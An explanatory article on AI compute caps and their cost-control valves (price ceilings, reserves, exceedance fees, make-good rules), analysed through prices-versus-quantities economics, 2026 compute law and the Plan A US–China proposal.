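# Price ceilings and paid rights to exceed a cap on AI compute

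## Compute caps and the ways to pay for exceeding them

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing work may go into training or running artificial intelligence. A government could apply one to a single training run, a company or a whole country, and several governments could agree on a shared cap. The cap's designers must also decide what happens when a developer needs more compute than it allows. Under a hard cap, no payment can lift the limit. Other designs include a cost-control valve, a rule that lets use rise above the cap when compliance becomes too expensive.

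Safety valves of this kind come from carbon markets, where regulators have used them for years, but for compute they remain largely an idea. Compute proposals published in 2026 contain permit trading, taxes or penalties, but none found so far includes a full price ceiling, which is a standing offer by the regulator to sell extra permits at a set price.

### What regulators would count

People use "compute" both for the hardware that runs AI and for the work the hardware does. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the work to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. The work is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

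Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips and weeks gives the total for a training run. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure used in European law, needs about 5,300 such chips for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips do not always work at their rated speed.

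A new chip does the work of several old ones, so chip counts have to be converted to a common unit. One common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. US export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak calculation rate by the bit length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H100 at 15,832 TPP and the newer B200 at about 36,000. By that measure, one B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents.

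Regulators like compute because they can measure it early and cheaply. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Rules based on compute are also hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a less capable model.

There is no standard method for measuring compute, and experts disagree about what to include in the total. A recital of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They note that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent, and that the largest share they know of is 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. They argue that exact methods hardly matter while the compute used in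 training quadruples every year. That is reasonable for a threshold that only decides which models deserve a closer look, but less so for a cap with a price attached, because a developer at the limit pays for every additional unit and would dispute a 14 percent difference.

A cap on compute also does not cap capability, because algorithms improve and the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

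### What a cap can cover

The narrowest kind of cap limits each training run. A developer may not use more than a given number of FLOP to train a single model, but it may train as many models below that limit as it likes, so total compute can keep growing.

A limit on a company's yearly R&D compute closes that gap. R&D compute is what a developer uses for experiments, data generation and training, rather than for serving customers. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so the regulator has to know which workload ran when. Companies can also split up to stay under the limit. US officials have met this problem in export control. According to National Law Review, a November 2026 rule makes data centers look into who owns their customers, so that companies cannot escape the controls through restructurings or spin-offs.

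A cap on a country's stock of chips avoids questions about how the chips are used. Inspectors count hardware, in H100-equivalents, wherever it is installed. The cap therefore covers chips that serve customers as well as those that train models, but not computing power that the country's companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk (2026) estimates that remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, though it describes its model's figures as illustrative.

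### A firm with 100 permits that wants 110

A regulator can divide a cap among many users by issuing permits, each of which gives the right to use or build one unit of compute. The number of permits equals the cap. The regulator may auction the permits, which raises public revenue, or hand them out free, for instance in proportion to past use. If holders may sell their permits, even those who got them free have a reason to economize, because a developer that uses a permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it.

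In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer holds 100 permits, each good for one unit of compute a year, and wants to use 110 units. The extra ten units are worth $15 million each to the developer, and other holders will sell permits for $12 million each. Where a rule sets an amount, it is $10 million per unit.

| Rule | What the developer does | Cost | Status of the extra ten units |
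|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap with trading | Buys ten permits from other holders, who use ten units fewer | $120 million | Lawful |
| Price ceiling | Buys ten new permits from the regulator | $100 million | Lawful |
| Reserve with six permits left | Buys six from the regulator and four from other holders | $108 million | Lawful |
| Exceedance fee | Uses 110 units, reports the excess and pays for it | $100 million | Lawful, without permits |
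| Fine | Uses 110 units and pays if the regulator finds out | $100 million, plus any further sanctions | Unlawful |

If trading is not allowed, or nobody wants to sell, the developer under the hard cap stops at 100 units, no matter how much it is willing to pay.

A price ceiling is a price at which the regulator sells as many extra permits as buyers want. The market price cannot stay above the ceiling, even for firms that don't buy from the regulator, because no one will pay another holder $12 million for a permit the regulator sells for $10 million.

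A reserve works in the same way until it runs out. It is a limited stock of extra permits that the regulator releases when the permit price reaches a set level. In the example, the developer arrives late, when the reserve has only six permits left, and has to buy the other four in the ordinary market, where the price may rise further.

An exceedance fee is a payment that makes it lawful to use more compute than a limit allows. For this developer, it costs the same as the price ceiling, and at a flat rate with no upper limit the two have much the same economic effect. However, a buyer at the price ceiling receives a permit, which it can resell or keep for next year if the rules allow, while a fee only covers excess already used. A fee can therefore work without a permit market, for example where each company has its own fixed limit.

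How much each valve raises total compute depends on its design. A make-good rule can limit the rise by requiring that units sold above the cap be offset, for example by lowering a later cap. If the regulator sold ten extra permits this year under such a rule, it might issue ten fewer next year.

### Fee or fine

The developer in the example pays $100 million under either the fee or the fine. If it pays the fee, the excess is lawful and it faces no further consequences. It may exceed the cap again next year at the same price.

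The excess remains unlawful even after the developer pays the fine. Depending on the statute, the regulator may also order the developer to stop, take ten permits out of its next allocation, suspend its licence or treat a second breach more severely. A company that depends on government contracts may also have to explain the breach to its customers. These consequences are hard to price in advance and can be worse than the fine.

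The label in the statute does not settle whether a charge is a fee or a fine. A legislature can call a charge a "penalty" but provide that paying it discharges every obligation, in which case it works as a fee. A genuine fine can also become an ordinary business expense if it is low and carries no further consequences. The developer would still be in breach, but the fine would not deter it.

A fine's deterrent effect also depends on how many breaches the regulator detects. If it finds only half, a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $50 million, and a developer that considers only money will compare that with the $150 million that the extra compute is worth to it. A fee has the same problem, since a developer can under-report its use to avoid paying. A fee therefore works only if developers who exceed the limit without reporting it face a fine.

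### Why anyone wants a valve

A regulator setting a cap does not know what meeting it will cost. The cost depends on how much compute developers will want when the cap applies and what they would lose by going without it. Developers know more about this than the regulator does, but they too are guessing about the following year.

Small errors in the forecast compound quickly. Suppose a regulator sets a cap two years ahead and sizes it for demand that grows fourfold each year, to 16 times today's level. If demand grows threefold a year instead, it reaches only nine times today's level, so the cap restricts no one and permits are almost worthless. If it grows fivefold, developers want 25 times today's level, 56 percent more than the cap allows, and the permit price rises until demand falls to the cap. The cap doesn't limit how high that price can go. With a price ceiling of $10 million per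 unit, every developer knows in advance the most it will have to pay.

The case for a valve is partly political. If a cap proves very costly and companies complain, a government may suspend it, fill it with exemptions or repeal it. A valve allows some compute above the cap so that the cap is more likely to survive. This is a sensible trade if risk rises gradually with compute, since a few percent more compute then adds only a little risk, but a bad one if the cap marks a point beyond which a system becomes dangerous, because companies could then pay to cross it.

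### The law in December 2026

Most compute figures now in legislation are thresholds, which do not limit how much compute a developer may use. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties sets a maximum, so a provider that fulfils them may train a model with ten times the threshold amount.

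US state laws work the same way at a higher threshold. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the duties as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, also requires a yearly independent third-party audit. A 2023 executive order set an earlier federal threshold, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

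Legal scholars have mostly defended this modest role. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to act as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, because compute is only a rough measure of risk. A binding cap would rely far more heavily on that measure. If set too low, it would stop a harmless model from being built, rather than just adding some paperwork as a threshold would.

Export controls come closer to a real limit on quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. For many countries, officials were to presume approval up to a cap per country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). This is the closest any government is known to have come to adopting a national chip cap. It never operated, because the department announced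 in May 2025, as the compliance date arrived, that it would not enforce the rule. The episode shows how easily a government can drop a quantity limit, but it is little evidence for or against the cost argument for valves, because a new administration had turned against the approach before anyone had to bear the cost.

Since January 2026, the United States has limited some chip sales to China in proportion to domestic sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter of the Nvidia H200 or a similar chip can obtain case-by-case review if it certifies, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of those to US customers. A supplier that ships 100,000 chips to US customers may therefore send up to 50,000 to China and Macau. The Bureau's conditions also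 include security checks and independent testing, but it does not list a payment that would raise the 50 percent limit.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's newest rule, released on 16 November 2026 and in effect three days later, restricts this (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the center gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 758 H100s. Linked data centers count together toward this threshold. Data centers that already provided such access have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote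 Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

None of this lets a company pay to exceed the cap. A data center that rents 757 H100s to Chinese companies and wants to rent out 800 must apply for permission. Officials review each application case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for the decision. Applicants also may not get a decision. ByteDance and Alibaba had earlier applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the government returned every application without action, ChinaTalk reports. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but that exemption depends on how the compute is used and can't be bought.

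WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has statutory authority for all of the rule, because officials had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside export control. A bill to extend the department's powers has not become law. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a compute cap with a cost-control valve, although this is hard to confirm for every national and state legislature. That could change in the United States, where the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. How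 Congress will respond is still unclear, and the states may act sooner.

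## How each valve changes total compute

A developer that wants ten more units pays the current permit price, but when the whole industry wants more, its buying raises that price. The valve's design then determines how far the price rises and how much total compute use changes.

### Four rules for the same cap

Suppose a country caps compute at 100 units a year. The figures here are invented, and money is in arbitrary units. Developers put compute to its most valuable uses first, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. When they use Q units, one more is worth 300 − 2Q to them after paying for chips and electricity. Without a cap they would stop at 150 units, because the next unit would be worth nothing.

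Under a hard cap, developers bid for the 100 permits until the price equals the value of the last unit, which is 300 − 2 × 100 = 100.

With a price ceiling of 60, developers keep buying permits until another unit is worth only 60 to them. Solving 300 − 2Q = 60 gives 120 units, so the regulator sells 20 permits beyond the cap.

A reserve of ten units with a release price of 60 also opens, because the permit price would otherwise be 100. Developers buy all ten, and total compute stops at 110 units. The last unit is then worth 80, so permits trade at 80. Anyone who bought from the reserve at 60 can resell at a profit of 20, unless the regulator auctions the reserve and keeps the difference.

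The exceedance fee in the example starts at 60 and rises by 3 with each unit above the cap, so when total compute is Q, the fee for the next unit is 60 + 3(Q − 100). Developers exceed the cap until the fee equals what the next unit is worth, which is 300 − 2Q. The two are equal at 108 units, where the fee is 84.

Suppose the value of compute rises by 100 at every level of use, to 400 − 2Q. This could happen because AI services earn more or because chips become cheaper, since the value is measured after costs.

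| Rule | Units at 300 − 2Q | Price of the last unit | Units at 400 − 2Q | Price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 150 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Hard cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Price ceiling of 60 | 120 | 60 | 170 | 60 |
| Reserve of 10 released at 60 | 110 | 80 | 110 | 180 |
| Exceedance fee of 60 + 3(Q − 100) | 108 | 84 | 128 | 144 |

Under the hard cap and the reserve, the increase in demand raises only the price. Under the price ceiling, it raises only compute, by 50 units. Under the exceedance fee, compute rises by 20 units and the price by 60. The more steeply the fee climbs, the less compute rises and the more the price does, so a very steep fee works almost like a hard cap.

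If demand is weak, the valves don't change total compute. With a demand curve of 240 − 2Q, permits trade at 40 under the cap, so nobody pays 60 for an extra one, and total compute is 100 units under all four rules.

The table doesn't show that a rising fee is weaker when companies are charged separately. No single company controls the industry's total, so a regulator would probably charge each company for its own excess. Suppose ten identical companies each have a limit of ten units. Each company's excess is a tenth of the industry's, so a fee that rises by 3 for each unit of a company's excess rises by only 0.3 for each unit of the industry's. Total use then reaches about 117 units instead of 108. The regulator would need a rise of 30 per unit to get back to 108. A large developer that split into ten companies would weaken a rising fee in the same way.

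### A reached ceiling works as a tax

Once developers are buying at the price ceiling, the cap no longer affects how much compute they use. If the regulator in the example cuts the cap from 100 units to 80, developers still use 120, because they buy until the next unit is worth 60. A plain tax of 60 on every unit would also lead them to use 120. The tighter cap changes only who gets the money, since the regulator now sells 40 permits instead of 20 and earns 2,400 instead of 1,200. A government could announce a stricter cap every year without reducing compute.

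As with any tax, the amount of harm that remains depends on the level. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the standard point that a tax lower than the harm each additional unit does to others leaves part of that harm unpriced. If the 120th unit causes harm of 90 and the developer pays 60 for it, others bear the remaining 30.

A fixed price ceiling also loosens as demand grows. In the table, use above the cap rises from 20 percent to 70 percent under the same rule. To hold the total at 120 units after demand rises, the regulator would have to raise the ceiling from 60 to 160. Climate policy has the same problem. In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997), the economist William Pizer noted that a constant carbon tax lets emissions grow in proportion to the economy, so the best tax in his simulations rose over time from about $7 per ton of carbon in 2010. Compute has grown much faster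 than any economy, so a ceiling that a legislature fixes for ten years could soon restrain very little.

Better software weakens a charge on compute in another way. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the tokens (fragments of words) that AI models produce, gives the example of a company that needs half as many operations to produce the same 1,000 tokens. The company pays half as much FLOP tax, though its output displaces the same economic value. Paying a ceiling price per FLOP would likewise cost less for the same output. To offset this, a regulator could raise the ceiling each year by an estimate of algorithmic progress, though developers would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

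### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

If the regulator knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, it could choose either a cap or a price and get the same result. It has to choose because it doesn't know. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman derived a formula in *Prices vs. Quantities* for how much better a fixed price does, on average, than a fixed quantity:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

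Weitzman wrote about goods such as clean air, of which people want more. For compute, the equivalent good is compute that developers give up. The symbols then mean the following:

- Δ is the expected advantage of the price over the quantity, in money. A negative value means that the quantity does better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, the cost to developers of giving up one more unit.
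- C″ is the slope of that marginal cost. In the example it is 2, because each further unit that developers give up costs them 2 more than the last.
- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, the harm that society avoids when developers give up one more unit. It is negative or zero, because the first units given up prevent the most harm. If each additional unit of compute does 3 more harm than the one before, B″ is −3.

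The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. A price does better when the harm from each additional unit of compute rises more slowly than the unit's value to developers falls, and a cap does better when the harm rises faster.

Suppose the regulator thinks the example's two levels of demand are equally likely and must commit before it knows which will occur. Each is 50 away from the average of 350 − 2Q, so σ² is 50², or 2,500. Suppose also that one more unit does harm of 150 when use is 100 units. At that level, one more unit is also worth 150 on average, so the best fixed cap is 100 and the best fixed price is 150. At that price, developers use 75 units if demand is low and 125 if it is high.

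If each further unit of compute does 1 more harm than the last, Δ is 2,500 × (−1 + 2) / 8 = 312.5, which favours the price. The regulator gains by letting developers use more compute when it is worth more to them. If each further unit does 3 more harm than the last, Δ is −312.5 and the cap is better, because the extra compute used when demand is high does too much harm.

Weitzman also warned about nearly flat costs, where a small error in the price produces a large error in the quantity. Suppose compute were worth 140 − 0.4Q instead of 300 − 2Q. Permits under the cap would trade at 100 as before, but a price ceiling of 60 would allow 200 units instead of 120. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how strongly developers respond to price before it offers a price ceiling, and it cannot learn this from the permit price under the cap.

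Uncertainty about harm drops out of the formula only if it is unrelated to uncertainty about cost. Weitzman added in a footnote that the case for a quantity limit is stronger when harm and cost tend to be high at the same time. This could well apply to AI, because a discovery that makes each unit of compute more productive would raise what developers will pay for it and might also make each unit more dangerous. Suppose harm in the example is 50 higher per unit when demand is high and 50 lower when demand is low. The cap then does better than the price by an average of 625, even if harm per unit does not rise with use, because developers facing a fixed price would buy the most compute when it was most harmful.

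Several governments could face this choice at once. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when governments' policies affect one another, each can still use the original formula to choose its best instrument, provided that their uncertainties are independent. Demand for AI compute probably rises and falls together across many countries, so these uncertainties may not be independent.

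### Permits combined with a fee

Weitzman compared a pure price with a pure quantity because both are simple and familiar, but he acknowledged that a two-tier price or some other mixture might do better. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) developed such a mixture for pollution. In Pizer's account, a polluter can buy a permit in the market or get one from the government at a fixed price. The scheme works as a hard cap if that price is so high that nobody pays it, and as a tax if the government issues so few permits that everyone pays it. A regulator that sets both the price and the number of permits can therefore choose a pure cap or a pure tax, so its best combination cannot do worse than either.

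Combining a cap with a price ceiling can do considerably better than either a hard cap or a fixed price. Suppose each additional unit of compute does 3 more harm than the last, and a hard cap of 100 beats a price of 150. The best total is 90 units if demand is low and 110 if it is high. The regulator issues 90 permits and offers more at a ceiling price of 180. If demand is low, permits trade at 120, below the ceiling. If demand is high, the price would rise to 220 without the ceiling, so developers buy another 20 permits at 180 and use 110 units. Society gains 250 in either case compared with the hard cap of 100. The combination reaches the best total in both cases because the example has only two possible levels of demand; with a whole range of levels, it would only come close.

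This argument supports adding a price ceiling to an existing cap only if the ceiling reflects the harm from the extra units. A ceiling chosen because companies can afford it may not. With the same harm, adding a ceiling of 60 to the cap of 100 would cause a net loss of 2,000 if demand is low and 8,750 if it is high.

To compare climate policies, Pizer ran a model of the world economy and climate thousands of times with different assumptions about growth, technology and damage. Pizer (2002), in *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*, reports that the best tax produced an expected gain five times as large as the best permit system. In the 1997 working paper, the gains are $337 billion for the tax and $69 billion for permits. The best combination of the two improved on the tax by only about $2 billion.

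The combination was much more valuable when the cap was too strict. Pizer tested a permanent limit at the 1990 level of emissions, a common target at the time but far stricter than the best permit policy in his model. Without a price ceiling, the limit produced an expected loss of nearly $3.4 trillion. A ceiling of $100 per ton reduced the loss to $287 billion, even though the chance that anyone would buy at that price in 2010 was barely one in four. A ceiling of $50 turned the loss into a gain of $146 billion, and $20 raised the gain to $272 billion. This is good evidence that if a regulator sets a compute cap far too low, even a rarely used price ceiling can prevent most of the loss. It is weaker evidence that the price ceiling should be low, because that result depends on how carbon causes damage.

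Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, and each year's emissions add little to the stock. Pizer calculated that ending all emissions in 1995 would have changed the accumulated excess by only 6 percent. One more ton in a given year therefore does about the same harm whether that year's emissions are high or low, so B″ is close to zero. By contrast, if total training compute quadruples every year, as Heim and Koessler report for training runs, the latest year accounts for three quarters of all the training compute ever used, and a large excess in that year would change the total substantially. Pizer's preference for a price may still hold for compute, but supporting it would require evidence about how harm from AI rises with use, and there is little such evidence.

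A price ceiling also lets buyers hoard permits if they can keep them for later years. Suppose the example's ceiling of 60 lasts one year and a hard cap follows, with demand expected to rise to 400 − 2Q. Without saved permits, the price in the second year would be 200. Leaving interest aside, developers would therefore buy 90 extra permits at 60 in the first year, use 20 and save 70, which would let them exceed the cap in both years. The economists Murray, Newell and Pizer proposed a reserve instead of an unlimited ceiling. With a reserve of ten, developers can add at most ten units in total, whether they use them now or later.

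An exceedance fee could in principle do better than any of these. If the regulator knew the harm from each additional unit, it could charge that amount, and developers would exceed the cap only when the compute was worth more than the harm. If that harm were 60 + 3(Q − 100), the table's totals of 108 and 128 units would both be right. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), the economist Zi Yang Kang notes Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a sufficiently flexible price schedule can beat a quantity control for this reason. But if the fee depends on each company's own excess, companies face different prices for the same compute. One developer might give up a unit worth 80 while another, less far over its limit, uses a unit worth 65. In *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (2010), Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington found that the best schedule is steeper when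 industry-wide costs are more uncertain, and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can observe.

### Harm that jumps at a threshold

Some people who favour compute limits think risk rises sharply at a level of capability where AI could, for example, escape human control. In Weitzman's terms, the benefit curve then has a kink, and he thought it unwise to rely on prices near a kink. One of his examples was the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Calero, who proposes a hard cap on research compute with a tax below it, uses the same argument.

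Suppose everyone knows that disaster follows if total use passes 115 units. Under the hard cap and the reserve in the table, use stays below 115 at both levels of demand. Under the fee, use is 108 units at first but passes 115 when demand rises. Under the price ceiling, it passes 115 in both cases. The reserve is as safe as the hard cap in this example because it limits use to a known maximum of 110. A known threshold is a reason to reject valves without an upper limit, but a regulator could still use a valve that has one.

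The cap also has to limit the quantity that creates the danger. If the threshold depends on how much compute goes into a single model, a yearly cap may only delay when a developer crosses it. A developer that held all 100 permits could complete a run of 115 units by spreading it over about 14 months.

Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and that weakens the case for a hard cap. Suppose crossing it would do harm of 20,000, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 250 units. Each additional unit in that range adds a 0.5 percent chance of crossing, which is an expected harm of 100. Expected harm therefore rises in a straight line, even though actual harm would come as a jump, so B″ is zero and a price is better than a cap under Weitzman's formula. The right price is 100, which gives 100 units if demand is low and 150 if it is high.

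If the regulator can narrow the threshold for disaster to between 110 and 130 units, units up to 110 are safe and each one after that adds a 5 percent chance of disaster, or an expected harm of 1,000. No developer in the example would pay that much for a unit, so the best total is 110 units at either level of demand. A hard cap or a reserve achieves that total. With a price ceiling of 60, developers would use 120 units when demand is low, which gives an even chance of disaster, and 170 when demand is high, which makes disaster certain.

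Wide uncertainty favours a price, but the right price can still be high. If crossing the threshold would cause harm of 2 million, each unit of compute in the wide range adds 10,000 in expected harm. A price of 10,000 per unit would stop developers from using any compute in that range.

Pizer examined this problem for climate change in *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003). He found that uncertainty about the threshold smooths out the curve of expected damage. His simulations left out that uncertainty and fixed the steep part of the curve at three degrees of warming, which favors quantity controls as much as possible. In the most extreme case, damage was negligible below three degrees and wiped out the economy above four. Quantity controls then gained over $600 billion more than a tax, but either policy gained about $34 trillion compared with doing nothing, so the choice between them changed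 the gain by less than 2 percent. The advantage of quantity controls did not exceed 10 percent in any of his cases.

This is partly because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so a limit on emissions does not directly limit warming. A regulator that wants to keep warming below three degrees has to set a lower limit than it otherwise would, just as it would have to set a higher tax. Compute caps have the same weakness because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to build a dangerous model. The hard cap of 100 in the example therefore cannot guarantee safety, even if the regulator knows exactly how much compute the dangerous model would need today.

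Pizer's result offers little reassurance about a low-priced valve. A price can work almost as well as a cap when a catastrophe is possible, but only if the government is willing to set it extremely high. The tax that did nearly as well as a strict limit began at $35 per ton in 2010 and passed $500 by 2060. When damage was assumed to rise smoothly instead, the best tax went from about $8 to $30 over the same period.

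These calculations assume that the regulator can assign probabilities to the danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that cannot, and that does not know what the developer will learn as its work proceeds. The rule with the best worst-case outcome is a fixed fee to begin, no further charge as development continues, and a hard quota at which development stops. In the paper's model, a charge that rises in proportion to development can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The developer sees no disaster, becomes slightly more optimistic and keeps paying to continue, even when a regulator with the same belief would want it to stop. The quota can change, but only in response to what the regulator learns. A price ceiling instead raises the limit whenever developers are willing to pay, and they may be willing mainly because they fear falling behind a rival.

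Kang also studies the worst case, but his regulator knows only the average harm per unit and how much users value the good, not whether those who value it most cause the most harm. The safest policy is then a maximum quantity for each user, because a tax mainly discourages people who value the good least and achieves little if the others cause the harm. For compute, the developers most willing to buy extra permits may well be the ones building the most capable models. Kang's result supports a limit on each company more than a tradable national cap, because under a national cap the keenest developer can buy other companies' permits. If the regulator had evidence that the keenest buyers did less harm than others, the same reasoning would favour a uniform tax.

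### When a later cut can make up for the excess

If the regulator in the example had a make-good rule like the one in California's carbon market, it would sell 20 extra permits at the ceiling price in the first year and lower the second year's cap from 100 to 80. If developers then used only 80 units, the two-year total would be 200, the same as under the hard cap.

But they will use only 80 units if the permit price stays below the ceiling in the second year. That would happen if demand fell to 200 − 2Q, because permits would then trade at 40. If demand stays at 300 − 2Q, a cap of 80 would push the price to 140, so developers buy 40 extra permits from the regulator at 60 and use 120 units again. If the regulator keeps following the rule, it lowers the third year's cap to 60 and sells 60 extra permits. By the sixth year the cap is zero, and developers still use 120 units, all bought from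 the regulator at the ceiling price.

A make-good rule therefore needs to stop developers from using the valve again to offset the reduction they owe. The law could suspend the price ceiling until developers have made up the excess, or use a reserve that does not reopen in the year they make it up. With an annual cap of 100 units and a reserve of ten, developers would use 110 units in the first year and 90 in the second. If the reserve reopened each year, they would use 100 units in the second year and every year after, and would never make up the original ten.

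Growing demand makes repayment harder to enforce. Suppose demand rises to 400 − 2Q in the second year and the price ceiling is unavailable. With a cap of 80, the permit price rises to 240. The 20 extra units were worth 1,600 to developers in the first year, but the 20 they give up in the second are worth 4,400. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby against the lower cap, and the government would face higher costs than those that led it to open the valve.

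Economists disagree about how useful it is to move permits between years. Weitzman, in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, found that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better than letting firms save permits or borrow them from later years, even when firms learn about costs two periods before the regulator. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, were much more favourable. In their model, the government adjusts later caps as it learns and firms anticipate this, which can produce the best possible result in every period. A make-good rule loses some of that flexibility if it fixes the repayment in advance, but letting the government decide the repayment later also lets it forgive the debt.

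Even full repayment may not undo the harm. For carbon dioxide it undoes most of it, because warming depends mostly on total accumulated emissions, so emitting a ton less next year offsets most of the effect of emitting a ton more this year. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* therefore recommends that regulators let firms save permits for pollutants that accumulate. Data centers' electricity use causes some harm of this kind, and a lower compute cap in a later year could offset those emissions.

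*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger from AI itself, and the distinction shows where repayment fails. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. If the danger in a month is proportional to the compute developers use, a month at 2 percent risk followed by a month at zero carries about the same total risk as two months at 1 percent, so a make-good rule can restore that total.

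If a developer uses the 20 extra units to train a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a cap of 80 the following year does not reverse that step. The developer still has the model, and other people may have copied it or learned how to build one. The state hazard also rises, because any later use involves a more capable system. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise assume in their model that once people have learned to make a bomb, they keep the knowledge.

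A lower cap in later years may still delay the next model. In Gan's model, safety research during that delay makes later models less dangerous. But Gan points out that a pause cannot undo a breach of a risk limit that happened before the pause began. If the main concern is that developers will cross a capability threshold, the regulator has to judge the risk before it sells the extra units.

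## AI 2040: Plan A, a traded cap on chips and robots

Plan A is a proposed agreement between the United States and China that includes a traded cap on AI chips and robots. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how both governments act in time, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, as saying that it isn't likely to happen but seems worth pushing for.

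The agreement would limit both how capable AI models may become and how many chips and robots each country may have. Both governments would raise the capability ceiling together and at the same rate. Companies would trade permits only under the cap on chips and robots, so buying more permits would let a company run more AI but not exceed the capability ceiling.

### Fourfold growth a year

By the early 2030s in the story, AI can run factories that build more chips and more robots. The participating countries, called the Consortium, confine this industry to special economic zones that they all monitor, and they limit growth in the production of compute and robots to fourfold a year. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the strategic reason in *Introducing Plan A*. If the US economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the United States would pull ahead by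 a factor of nine in ten years.

The US cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Companies want more of both, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Published accounts of the plan give no price for a compute permit. According to *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend.

The plan limits growth in the production of compute and robots to fourfold a year, or two doublings. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan gives the limit as one doubling a year. Their figure may describe the whole economy, since they put GDP growth in 2032–33 at about 85 percent, a little less than one doubling.

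The caps are far above present levels. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected that the whole world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the US cap for 2032 is 50 times that. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* estimates that a shortage of precision gearing currently limits humanoid robot output to about 500,000 a year, and that factories now make a thirtieth of that. At 500,000 a year, making 80 million robots would take 160 years.

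The fourfold limit therefore matters only if AI accelerates industry as much as the story assumes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year and expects growth to slow to 1.25-fold by 2031 because chipmaking equipment is scarce. If that forecast is right, the cap on compute will have no effect.

According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips if their production were heading for about twice current levels. Manufacturers might also redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, and could then sell these without limit.

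### How each country would count the other's chips

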